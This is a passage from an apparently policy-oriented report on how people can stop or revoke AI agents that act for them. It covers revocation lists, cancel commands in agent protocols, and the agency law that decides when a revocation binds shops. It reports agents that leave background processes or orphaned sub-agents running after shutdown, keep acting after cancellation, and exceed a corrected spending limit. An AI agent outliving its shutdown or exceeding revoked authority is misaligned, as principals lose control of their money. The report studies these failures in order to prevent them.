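*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a published list that gives each credential a position in a long row of bits and can cover millions of credentials. A merchant downloads the row and checks the credential's position, so the issuer doesn't learn which customer the merchant is dealing with. The specification, which was in final editing in November 2026, has separate values for "invalid" and "suspended", which correspond to a revocation and a freeze.

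The merchant decides how often to download a new list. One example in the specification uses an interval of 12 hours. Suppose an issuer publishes lists at 01:00 and 13:00, and a principal revokes a credential at 01:01. A merchant that downloads the old list at 12:59 and keeps it for 12 hours will accept the credential until 00:59 the next day, almost 24 hours after the revocation. A merchant that checks whenever a new list is due would learn of the revocation at 13:00. Looker and colleagues recommend keeping each list for a fixed time after download, because this spreads out the downloads, and reserve checking when a new list is due for critical uses. Payments by AI agents are surely a critical use, and they also need much shorter intervals.

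With pushed signals, the issuer contacts the counterparties instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, approved three final specifications for such signals (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*) on September 2, 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*). The Shared Signals Framework delivers the messages, and *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines what some of them mean. A "session revoked" message ends a signed-in session, and a "credential change" message reports that someone has changed or cancelled a password or other credential. The specification covers "human or robotic users," so it could apply to AI agents. But it only works between companies that have agreed to exchange messages, and a typical online shop has no such agreement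 with its customers' banks.

Microsoft uses this approach for services such as Outlook and Teams. It aims for a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The approach doesn't cover guest accounts or some combinations of apps and services. Where it applies, Microsoft lets access tokens last up to 28 hours because it relies on the signals to end access sooner. This makes the apps more stable, but if a signal gets lost, the old token may work for much longer than an ordinary one-hour token would.

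### Whether one switch could cover everything

Germany has had a single number for blocking payment cards, 116 116, since 2005. It operates around the clock and connects callers to their card's issuer. Callers can also use it to block some other items, such as SIM cards and the online function of the national identity card, if the issuer participates. But blocking a debit card at the bank doesn't stop German shops from collecting money by direct debit, which requires only the card and a signature. To prevent that, the customer has to report the loss to the police, who send the card details to retailers through a separate system called KUNO.

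In the United States, a credit freeze stops credit bureaus from releasing a person's file to most new lenders. Federal law has made freezes free since 2018. It requires a bureau to place a freeze within one business day of a phone or online request and lift it within one hour, or to do either within three business days of a request by mail. A consumer must ask each of the three national bureaus separately for a freeze. A fraud alert, which requires lenders to take extra care to verify an applicant's identity, needs only one request because the first bureau must pass it on to the other two.

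The fraud alert is the better model for AI agents in this respect, because it makes the institutions spread the message. The freeze is useful mainly because it shows that a legal deadline is feasible. Its one-business-day limit would be far too slow for an agent, because a request made on Friday evening might not take effect until Monday. Notification is also easier in both American systems than it would be for agents, since there are only three national bureaus to notify. An agent may have credentials from a dozen banks, shops and wallets, and its principal may not remember them all.

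No comparable public service appears to exist for AI agents, though several proposals would supply parts of one. The narrowest, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), is a draft standard that lets a security tool or an outside identity service ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. Each request covers only one issuer, and it would also disconnect apps the user wants to keep.

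China has built a national identity system that a wider switch could use. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026 and links each agent to a verified person without telling businesses who that person is. Services that require accountability check an agent's credential at every call, so revoking it takes effect at the next call. Other services may accept calls without the credential, and revoking it wouldn't stop an agent there.

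*Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a registry of agents with a "legal kill switch" to end an agent's authority. If such a switch also cancelled every credential derived from the revoked one, the principal wouldn't have to trace each copy of the agent's authority. The switch would still depend on counterparties refusing unregistered agents, or at least checking the registry before they act.

A broad switch can also stop too much. If two people share a household assistant, for instance, one may withdraw permission while the other wants it to keep working. *VERA* (2026) argues that a revocation should name the particular delegation that has ended, so that an agent with another valid source of authority stays active. That suits a considered revocation better than an emergency, when a principal may not know in the first few minutes which delegation is causing the trouble. A broad freeze followed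 by a narrow revocation would then serve her better.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, and it is pending in committee. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, identify or develop standards for delegating and revoking consent. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from its register, but that would affect all of the provider's customers, and the bill doesn't set up a number or website where one customer could stop one agent everywhere. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes a workshop whose participants wanted people to be able to revoke or adjust an agent's permissions easily. That would be hard if people had to visit every issuer.

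The quickest improvement would probably be a service modeled on 116 116 that forwards a freeze request to the issuers involved. It wouldn't require a new identity system, but agent providers would have to keep a list of the credentials each agent holds and make it available in an emergency.

### Who may press the switch

The principal should be able to freeze her own agent, but deciding who else may do so is harder. An emergency switch can't require much proof of identity, because a person whose agent is spending her money may have lost control of her phone or e-mail. But having fewer checks makes it easier for somebody else to use the switch against her.

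Carers often notice a problem first. A carer with a power of attorney that covers finances can usually give the bank instructions once the bank has registered the document. US credit-freeze law similarly lets parents freeze the files of children under 16, and representatives freeze those of incapacitated adults, after proving their authority. An informal carer, such as a neighbor who helps with shopping, has no such document, but a bank could still treat the neighbor's report as a reason to pause the agent's payments for a few hours and contact the account holder.

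Joint account holders can usually give instructions without each other's consent, so either could ask the bank to stop an agent from using the shared account. That seems fair, since both stand to lose the money. But neither should be able to stop an agent from using the other's own accounts and cards. When joint holders are in dispute, UK banks often block the account or require both to approve payments, which protects the balance but can leave one of them without money for rent or food.

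An abusive partner could use a freeze to leave the victim unable to pay. A partner who knows her passwords and security answers might freeze the assistant that pays her bills on the day she moves out. Lodderstedt and colleagues see little danger in a stranger guessing someone's token and cancelling it, since the stranger could do much more damage by using the token. This reasoning fails when the person's aim is to stop the victim's payments. Lifting the freeze may not restore service immediately. Microsoft reports typical delays of 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange after an administrator re-enables a disabled user.

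The partner may also want to keep an agent running. If he set up the assistant, he may control the account she would need to stop it, and an alert sent to a shared phone would reveal that she had tried. A status list could also reveal the freeze to a partner who has a copy of the agent's credential. Looker and colleagues point out that anyone who keeps a credential's position on a list can check it repeatedly, and that a "suspended" entry discloses more than an "invalid" one.

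Because of these risks, a freeze should be easy to start but limited in what it does. It should stop the agent but leave the principal's own card and login working, so that a malicious freeze inconveniences her without cutting off access to her money. A freeze requested by someone else should end after a day or so unless she confirms it. Confirmation messages should go to a contact point she chose in advance and nobody else can change. Lifting a freeze she placed herself should require stronger proof of identity than placing it did, because otherwise a partner who knows her password could turn the agent back on.

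## Why a revoked agent can still act

Transaction B, the $250 transfer made after Maya disconnected her assistant, was already queued when she disconnected it. The program that processed the queue was not required to check whether she still wanted the queued work done.

Other unfinished work can also outlast a revocation. A scheduled task may pay the rent on the first of every month, or buy shoes when the price drops. A hotel may be holding a room that a later message will turn into a booking. The agent may have given a credential to a sub-agent (another agent it started or hired for part of the job), and cancelling the first agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the sub-agent's. A payment system may check the token when it prepares a payment but not when it sends the money.

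*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that programs an agent has launched can keep running independently, and that stopping the agent could set off further activity. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that the widely used Claude and Gemini agents leave background processes behind.

### Cancelling a task is only a request

Many agents use two shared protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to outside tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to pass tasks to each other. Both have a cancel command, but neither guarantees that the command will work.

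The Model Context Protocol's rules for long-running tasks are in an extension to its July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under those rules, set out in *Tasks*, the agent's software asks to cancel a task by sending its identification number to the server running it. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgement, and may later change to "completed" instead of "cancelled." The software that sent the request may delete its records of the task immediately, without checking what happened. An app could therefore tell its user that it had cancelled a payment that was still going ahead.

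Cancelling a task in A2A may also fail. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, quotes A2A's warning that "success is not guaranteed." A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one at a time, according to the same paper. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A software library, adds that a task may not support cancellation at all. Google Cloud's *Method* tells developers to expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation, but the absence of updates doesn't show whether a payment went through.

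These promises are weak because a server can't guarantee that it will stop every task. The request to stop may arrive after the server has sent a payment that it can't recall.

### Failures in the agent's own software

The cancel command can also fail inside the software that runs the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small programs with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect.

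In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the software reported the run as cancelled. Whether one did depended on details a user can't see. LangGraph, for example, cleanly stopped a tool written so that Python could interrupt it, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, even the first kind of tool finished its action after the cancellation.

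Time limits were just as inconsistent. Some frameworks reported that time had run out and then let the action finish. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action took effect anyway. OpenAI's framework didn't allow a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which at least avoided misleading users into thinking the limit would stop the tool.

Approval prompts can also fail when an agent starts two actions at once. If one pauses for approval, the other can go ahead before the user has a chance to reject it. Khan found this in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. In 1,200 runs with four older AI models, on three tasks likely to cause the problem, an action took effect during the pause 215 times. The problem seems rarer in ordinary use, because the models mostly made changes one at a time on an independent set of customer-service tasks. Still,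 an approval step in the agent's own software is less reliable than one at the bank, which can hold the transfer itself.

Resuming an agent after a pause can also repeat its actions. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from the beginning, so an action taken earlier in that step happens twice. If a provider builds a freeze this way, the agent could repeat a payment when the customer lifts the freeze.

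Khan also collected 13 public reports of such failures from users of three frameworks. Two concerned cancellation. In one of them, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. The reports show that the failures happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

Switching to sturdier software helps only partly. Temporal, a system designed to keep long jobs running through crashes, prevented repeated actions. However, a Temporal job receives a cancellation only when it checks in with the server. A test job that never checked in completed its action after the cancellation, but the same job stopped properly when it checked in.

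Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it takes effect. In the same 1,200 runs, the gate blocked every action that the framework would have let through. It works only if the agent cannot bypass it, which is hard to ensure when several companies handle parts of the same job.

### What it takes to prove that an agent has stopped

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses revocation when several companies are involved. In its opening example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its operator then cancels the task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process end. All the visible signs suggest that the agent has stopped. But the queue had already accepted the message, and a worker program on another machine picks it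 up and turns the reservation into a purchase.

Each of the three signs is accurate but proves less than the operator needs:

| What the operator sees | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of the cancellation | The server received the request or tried to cancel | The task, or work it started elsewhere, finishes |
| Revocation of the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials, or orders already accepted, still work |
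| End of the process | One program has stopped running | Queues, schedules and outside services carry on |

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol with three main parts. It ends with a signed certificate that the old authority can no longer cause anything new.

The first is a "cut," a permanent entry in a central record that retires the current numbered version of the principal's grant of authority. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue a new credential, delegate a task or widen a permission. The cut also creates a fixed list of every service and queue where the agent's work could continue and every message already sent under the old authority. However, the cut doesn't stop a job that already has permission to run.

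To stop those jobs, each service that can carry out an action, such as a bank or a shop, needs a "fence". The fence belongs at the last point where the service decides whether to go ahead, because after that the action no longer needs permission. Once the fence is in place, the service refuses any request that relies on the retired version. Services put up their fences at different times, so one may accept an old request after the cut but before its own fence is in place. It must then issue a receipt for that request, which can't lead to any further action.

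The third part accounts for messages in transit. Suppose an agent provider's queue sends its last payment job at 12:01 and reports that it is empty. The bank's system also reports that it is empty, because the job hasn't arrived. Both reports are true, yet the payment goes through at 12:02. To prevent this, each message between services has its own ID, and the record must show whether a listed service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

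A verifier then reaches one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: every fence is in place, every message and earlier action is accounted for, and the old authority can't cause a new action at any listed service.
- Not quiescent: there is evidence of something still live, such as an open job or a message with no recorded outcome.
- Indeterminate: evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, so the verifier can't tell.

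Waiting never changes a verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent." If a service doesn't reply for an hour, the verdict stays indeterminate. It may stay that way permanently for some services, because a service that reveals nothing about its pending work looks the same from outside whether or not it still holds a payment. One known live job makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if other services haven't reported.

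A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that every program has stopped, that the agent has finished its task, or that anyone has reversed an earlier payment. Suppose Maya's disconnect button had made a cut at noon. If a fence had gone up by 12:05 in front of the program that sends transfers, that program would have refused transfer B. If the fence had gone up at 12:45, B would already have gone through. The provider would have had to issue a receipt for B, but could then have received a "quiescent" verdict even though Maya's $250 was gone. The payment rules determine who must bear that loss.

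Because the assistant uses Maya's own password, the only effective way for her bank to block it would be to suspend the login for everyone. A block at the provider would work only if it covered every copy of the password.

### The tests and their limits

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran it through 17 scenarios. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it, and then presented the action after acknowledging the cancellation. The outcome depended on the fence:

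| What the researchers did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the task and made a cut | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the task, made a cut and put up a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart and against a program that had loaded its information before the cut. In two scenarios with missing evidence, the system correctly returned "indeterminate." All 17 scenarios produced the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

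A separately written checker reviewed the records and gave matching results for all 17. The researchers then corrupted records in 44 ways, such as moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, which suggests that it checked the order and meaning of events, not just whether the fingerprints matched.

These results show that the design can work, but they are far from a trial with real money. Zhu and Wang wrote the software, the scenarios, the expected outcomes and the checker. The system contacted no outside services, and its "payments" were entries in a file. Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never issues a false "quiescent" verdict, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every action passes through a fence. Those conditions would be the hardest to meet in practice,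 since an agent may have used dozens of shops and a bank may have no reason to install a fence for somebody else's software.

### Sub-agents left running

An agent that divides its work among sub-agents is harder to stop than one that works alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "orphaned" sub-agents, which keep running unseen after someone shuts down the supervising agent that started them. The report treats this as a gap in how organizations track their agents, and doesn't estimate how common it is.

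The most direct remedy is for the supervising agent to pass the shutdown order to every agent below it. This may fail if the supervisor has crashed or been hijacked, so sub-agents also need a time limit after which they stop on their own. Reid and colleagues recommend both, along with caps on how many sub-agents can run and how many resources they can use.

A live sub-agent may also act on permission that is out of date. In one of the report's examples, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Checking again just before the purchase would have prevented this. The same applies to every agent in a chain, since a revocation at the top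 won't stop an agent further down that never checks for it.

### Why stopping everything can be a mistake

Cutting off every agent below a revoked one deals with orphaned sub-agents, but it can also stop sub-agents that someone else still has permission to use. Suppose Ana and her brother Ben have a joint account for their father's care, and each can approve payments alone. Each has an AI assistant, and both assistants instruct the same bill-paying agent, which uses a transfer agent. If Ana revokes her assistant's right to instruct the bill-paying agent, a system that cuts off everything below that link will stop both shared agents. Ben's payment to the carer will then fail, although he never withdrew his permission.

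*VERA* gives an exact rule for such cases. It treats the agents as a network in which each link is one delegation. An agent should lose its authority only if every path from a principal to that agent uses the withdrawn link:

**agents to stop = agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents still reachable after it**

Before Ana withdraws her authority, the bill payer and the transfer agent both have authority from the principals. They still have it afterward through Ben's assistant, so neither should stop. If Ben had never used them, Ana's withdrawal would leave them with no authority, and both should stop.

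*VERA* compares this rule with simpler ones by replaying 1,960 withdrawals in LangGraph workflows. In the 320 cases where a shared agent still had valid permission from elsewhere, cutting off everything below the withdrawn link always stopped the agent wrongly, while this rule always kept it running. Limiting the shutdown to one company's systems caused the opposite error. In all 880 cases where agents at another company should have lost their authority, that approach missed some of them. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the figures don't measure how common either error is in real use.

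An agent can stay active after everyone who authorized it has withdrawn permission, if the withdrawals happen at the same time. If Ana and Ben both dismiss the bill payer at once, a system that processes each request separately may leave it running because, each time, the other sibling's permission still appears to be in place. The system has to remove both permissions before checking who is still authorized. In tests on random networks, handling the withdrawals separately left at least one agent wrongly active in about 21% of cases.

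The rule determines which agents keep their authority, but doesn't cover jobs they have already accepted. A payment that the bill payer queued on Ana's instructions shouldn't go ahead merely because the bill payer still works for Ben. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, it can continue only if the system expressly transfers it to Ben's authority, without changing the payment or widening the permission. Ben's authority must also be sufficient by itself, so if the account required both siblings to approve payments, Ana's withdrawal would end the job.

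### What to ask a provider to certify

"We have disconnected your agent" is too vague to rely on. A bank could require a fuller statement as a condition of letting an agent provider connect to its accounts, and a customer could ask the provider's support team for the same information:

- when the agent's authority ended, and when each service began refusing requests that relied on it;
- which queues, schedules, sub-agents, stored credentials and outside services the provider checked;
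- which payments went through before those refusals began, with their times and amounts;
- what happened to every instruction already sent to another company;
- which jobs are continuing on someone else's authority, and whose;
- what the provider couldn't check.

The last item matters because a provider that can't see into another company's systems should mark that part "indeterminate" instead of leaving it out. The statement also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its actions. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the records and shutdown controls where agents can't alter them, then checking for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after the shutdown. A digital signature would show who made the statement but not whether it was true, so a bank should confirm for itself whatever it controls, such as whether the old login still works.

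Even an unfavorable answer can be useful if it comes quickly. An accurate report to Maya at 12:05 on Monday would have been "not quiescent: one transfer of $250 is due at 12:30," which would have given her 25 minutes to call her bank.

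## When revocation binds the other side of a contract or signature

Maya ended her assistant's permission at noon on Monday by telling its provider. If the assistant had ordered a lamp at one o'clock from a shop that didn't know this, she might still have had to pay for it, because the shop would still have had good reason to believe the assistant was acting with her permission.

Barnes (2021) dates this kind of protection for outsiders to the 19th century and quotes an 1891 article by future Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes traced the public's belief in an agent's authority to "the principal's own conduct in employing an agent." The protection makes practical sense after a revocation because the principal can usually correct a false belief with one message, whereas a shop would have to ask about every order.

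### How actual authority ends

Under the American Law Institute's rules, a revocation ends actual authority when the agent has notice of it. If the provider counts as Maya's agent, her revocation took effect when her disconnect request reached it. The provider's terms of service can't prevent this. A clause requiring 30 days' notice might leave Maya owing a fee, but the provider would have no authority to spend her money during those 30 days.

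The main exception to the right to revoke authority is a power given as security. For example, a borrower might let a lender sell pledged shares if the loan goes unpaid, and the borrower can't cancel that power at will because it protects the lender. A shopping assistant's authority exists for the customer's benefit, so a provider couldn't make it irrevocable just by calling it a power given as security.

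Actual authority can also end without a revocation. It ends when the agent should realize that the principal would no longer agree, for instance because the concert she wanted to attend has moved to another city. The principal's death also ends it, but only once the agent has notice. An assistant might keep renewing a dead customer's subscriptions with full authority until the family contacts the provider. If the family tells a shop directly, the authority also ends with respect to that shop. A provider generally loses its authority when it starts to wind itself up, even if its servers keep placing orders.

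### Authority that outlasts a revocation

Apparent authority lasts until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Because the test applies to each outsider separately, the same revocation can take effect against one shop on Monday and against another a month later.

The rule sets no time limit, and the outcome depends largely on what the outsider can see. A shop can't tell from a saved card number that the customer's permission has ended. But if the agent uses a signed mandate that expires after an hour, a shop that accepts it the next day can't reasonably believe it still applies. A short expiry therefore protects the principal legally as well as technically, even against a shop she never contacts.

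The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, also requires that the outsider justifiably relied on what the principal said or did, and was harmed by doing so. This helps a principal who acts quickly. A shop that learns of the revocation before it packs the goods can hardly claim that it shipped them in reliance on the principal's earlier conduct.

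A principal can also become liable by staying silent. Under the related rule of estoppel, a person who never presented anyone as her agent may still be liable to someone who suffered a loss by believing that a transaction was on her account. It's enough that she carelessly caused the belief, or that she knew of it, knew others might act on it, and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose Maya had seen transfer B, realized that the assistant was still running, remembered that a shop had her card on file, and then done nothing for a week. The shop could have argued that her silence made her liable.

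### What counts as notice

A person can have notice of a fact without knowing it. Under the Maine Legislature's *Notice; knowledge*, the state's version of a Uniform Commercial Code definition, a person has notice of a fact if she actually knows it, has received a notification of it, or has reason to know it from everything else she knows. The Code governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, and the American Law Institute defines notice in much the same way for agency law.

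A notification can count even if nobody reads it. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Knowledge and notice*, which concerns partnerships, a person receives a notification when it comes to her attention or is duly delivered to her place of business or any other place she holds out for receiving communications. The Commercial Code has a similar rule, under which a customer who wrote to the address on a shop's "contact us" page would be in a stronger position than one who wrote to an address from an old press release.

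Under the Code, a notification to an organization takes effect for a particular transaction when it reaches the person handling that transaction, or when it would have reached her if the organization had used reasonable routines for passing on important information. If a shop's support desk normally forwards cancellations within two hours, a cancellation that arrives at 14:00 should take effect by about 16:00, even if an employee forgot to forward it. The cancellation would probably not yet be effective for an order sent at 14:10.

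The payment system may give the other side reason to know that an agent's authority has been revoked. If a card network tells a shop that a customer has cancelled her agent's token, the shop has good reason to doubt that the agent's next order is authorized, even if it arrives with a different card number. An ordinary decline is much weaker evidence, because cards are declined for many reasons.

The American Law Institute's older restatement, from 1958, also let principals use a notice in a local newspaper to inform people who had not dealt with the agent before, but it generally required individual notice to people who had given the principal credit through the agent. A public list of revoked AI agents would be a modern counterpart with the same weakness, because the shop may never have looked at it.

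### Powers of attorney and the German rules

A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another, often over a bank account or a house. Banks tend to refuse these documents without legal protection, so legislatures have generally protected those who accept them more strongly than the common law protects a shop that takes an ordinary order.

More than half of US states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Section 119, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney*, lets someone who accepts a notarized power in good faith treat it as still in force unless she actually knows that it has ended. A business that acts through employees lacks actual knowledge if the employee handling the transaction lacks it. A letter of revocation on a manager's desk therefore doesn't count against the bank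 if the teller who honors the power doesn't know it was revoked. West Virginia makes an exception for land, where the buyer loses this protection if the principal has already filed a notice of termination with the county.

The UK's Powers of Attorney Act 1971 has a similar rule. If someone deals with the holder of a revoked power without knowing of the revocation, the transaction is as valid in that person's favor as if the power still existed. Knowing about an event that ends the power, such as the principal's death, counts as knowing about the revocation. Under the act, the holder also isn't liable for using the power without knowing that it had ended.

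Under German law, how a principal must withdraw an agent's authority depends on how she granted it. In the Civil Code's English text, published by the Federal Office of Justice, a principal may revoke authority by telling either the agent or the outsider. But if she had told the outsider about the authority, it remains in force toward him until she tells him it has ended. If she announced it publicly, she must withdraw it in the same way. If the agent carries a letter of authorization, the authority lasts until the letter is returned to her or she has it declared invalid through a public notice, which takes effect a month after its last publication. These rules do not protect an outsider who knows or ought to know that the authority has ended.

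A signed mandate for an AI agent resembles the German letter of authorization, but returning a digital file doesn't ensure that no copies remain. If a court applied the German rule to mandates, a principal would need a substitute for returning the letter, such as a status list or a message to every shop that might hold a copy. The month-long public notice would be too slow to stop an agent that can spend the principal's money in minutes.

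The rules differ most when the outsider could have learned of a revocation but didn't:

| Rule | When it applies | What removes the outsider's protection | Effect of an unread e-mail at the right address |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency and sales law | Most dealings through an agent | Notice, including reason to know | Probably removes it, once ordinary routines should have brought the message to light |
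| Uniform Power of Attorney Act | Notarized powers of attorney | Actual knowledge or bad faith | Probably none |
| UK Powers of Attorney Act 1971 | Powers of attorney made by deed | Knowledge | Probably none |
| German Civil Code, sections 170 to 173 | Authority that the principal announced or documented to outsiders | Knowledge, or facts the outsider ought to know | Probably removes it |

Maya's login and card number don't amount to a power of attorney under either the American or the British statute. The rules on actual knowledge would matter more if providers began asking customers to sign formal powers of attorney. That could make banks and shops more willing to deal with AI agents, but customers would find it harder to make a revocation effective.

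### Whether these rules fit software

If a court treats the assistant as a tool, as Kleinberger's textbook (2011) would, and also decides that the provider isn't Maya's agent, then she never gave anyone authority in the technical sense. The shop would then argue that the order was hers because it came from her own tool.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives the shop some support. The Utah Code's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature* (2012) attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. The other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The uniform act's official commentary treats what a person's program does as her own act. The tool view therefore seems at first to be worse for Maya than the agency view, because a tool has no authority for her to revoke.

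Even if a record counts as Maya's, its effect under the same section depends on the context when it was made, including any agreement between the parties. Under contract law, a record generally means what a reasonable person in the shop's position would have understood it to mean. A shop that has read Maya's message disowning future orders from her assistant can't reasonably take the next order as her consent. Under both the tool view and the agency view, the outcome therefore usually depends on what the shop knew, or had reason to know, when it acted.

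Agency law and the tool view can still produce different results if Maya did nothing to create the shop's belief. Suppose the assistant had found an old card number in her e-mail and used it to open an account at a shop she had never heard of. Under agency law, the shop would struggle to trace its belief to anything she did. Under the tool view, the shop could argue that she chose the program, gave it access to her e-mail, and should bear the risk of what it did there.

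Under agency law, the shop's belief counts only if Maya "held out" the assistant as having authority. The clearest way she could do this is by registering the assistant in her shop account as an approved buyer. Paying for several of its earlier orders without complaint would also support the shop's case. A card number alone is weaker evidence because thieves have card numbers too. The bank login she gave the assistant doesn't support the shop's belief, because the shop never sees it.

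Often the shop won't know that software placed the order. The assistant signs in as Maya, so the shop believes it is dealing with her. Apparent authority fits this case poorly because the shop has no belief about an agent. Estoppel fits better because it requires only a belief that the transaction is on her account. The shop may have no way to recognize the assistant's orders, so when Maya tells it that the assistant has lost its authority, she should also ask it to refuse any order from her account until she confirms it.

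### Telling a merchant's bot

Maya might report the revocation in a shop's chat window and get a reply from a language model. A program doesn't know anything in the legal sense, so under the power-of-attorney statutes, a message that only a bot had processed probably wouldn't count as actual knowledge. The employee rule in section 119 fits automated shops badly, because if no employee handles a transaction, no employee can have actual knowledge. A company could then keep its protection indefinitely by removing people from the process. A court would have to rely on the separate good-faith requirement to avoid that result.

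The ordinary notice rules are easier to apply, because they depend partly on where the message went. A shop that labels a chat window "help with an order" is presenting it as a place for messages about orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also treats an electronic message as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for messages of that type, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. A chat window that only recommends products would be a much weaker choice, and so would any chat if the shop's terms clearly direct such messages elsewhere.

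The bot's reply also matters. If the bot confirms that it has blocked the assistant, the shop will find it hard to argue that Maya should have written to somebody else. Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot's promise and failed, which suggests that a court would be unlikely to accept that argument. If the bot replies that it can't help with account security and gives a phone number, a careful customer would call it.

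Businesses can agree in advance on when a revocation binds the other side. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft clauses for companies whose systems trade with each other in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. They prepared the draft for the European Law Institute, which has not yet adopted it. Its definition of what an automated system may do includes giving notices required by the contract, so two companies could agree that one company's system may notify the other's that an agent has lost its authority.

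The draft also lets companies list which systems may trade under the contract, and it offers several options for what happens if a company uses an unlisted one. Under one, the contract's terms don't cover the system's actions. Under another, the company still bears the legal effects of those actions and must compensate the other side for losses. A company that plans to revoke agents by removing them from the list should avoid the second option, or at least say in the contract that it no longer "uses" an agent it has removed. Otherwise the other side could argue that the agent's later orders still bind the company.

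### Statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets programs form contracts without human review, but has no special rule for a program whose user has withdrawn permission. Section 10, its rule on errors, offers only limited help. It lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the mistake, must not have benefited from what she received, and must take reasonable steps to return it.

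Stern and Greenwood read this rule as letting a customer reverse a purchase when her shopping assistant's provider gave her no way to catch its mistakes, and they note that no contract term can take that right away. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise advises providers to add confirmation prompts because of the rule. That reading is uncertain because the rule refers to an error by the individual, and with an AI assistant the error is often the program's. A shop could also argue that its checkout page offered a chance to correct the order, even if only the assistant saw that page.

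Another part of section 10 could help a customer who has arranged a safeguard with the shop. Suppose they agree that the shop will text her a code before accepting an altered order. The assistant orders one chair, a transmission error changes the order to ten, and the shop skips the text. She can avoid the altered order if she followed the procedure and the text would have revealed the change. A correctly transmitted order from a revoked agent contains no such change, so she would have to rely on the rules about authority and notice.

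The UN's trade-law commission addressed unexpected behavior more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to a party as the parties have agreed. Without an agreement, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. According to the guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, and who benefited from the action.

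Each side could use those factors after a revocation. The shop would point out that Maya deployed the assistant and that the goods were coming to her address. Maya would answer that she had given up control, or tried to, and was no longer using the system for any purpose. The model law doesn't settle the point and leaves agency law in place. It also separates attribution from liability, so attributing an action to Maya wouldn't by itself make her liable for it.

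Article 8 would then give Maya a good defense. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Maya had disconnected the assistant and told the shop by e-mail that she expected no more orders. The shop might reply that after transfer B she could well have expected the assistant to keep going, but that argument seems weak because the shop had her warning before it acted. However, countries can adopt the model law without Article 8. It was made optional because some drafters thought existing rules on mistake were enough and feared that a new rule would interfere with them.

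### When a signing certificate loses its validity

A shop or supplier that receives a digitally signed order needs to know whose key made the signature. A certification authority issues and signs a certificate that links a public key to a named person or company. Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*, gives the example of an employee whose certificate lets her sign for her employer. When she leaves, the certification authority may need to revoke the certificate and add it to a published list of revoked certificates, which recipients should check before they rely on a signature.

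Revoking a certificate is different from revoking authority. A valid certificate helps to show whose key signed an order, but the key's owner may already have told the supplier to ignore such orders. A company may also replace a certificate because its key has leaked, while the employee or agent that used it keeps its authority.

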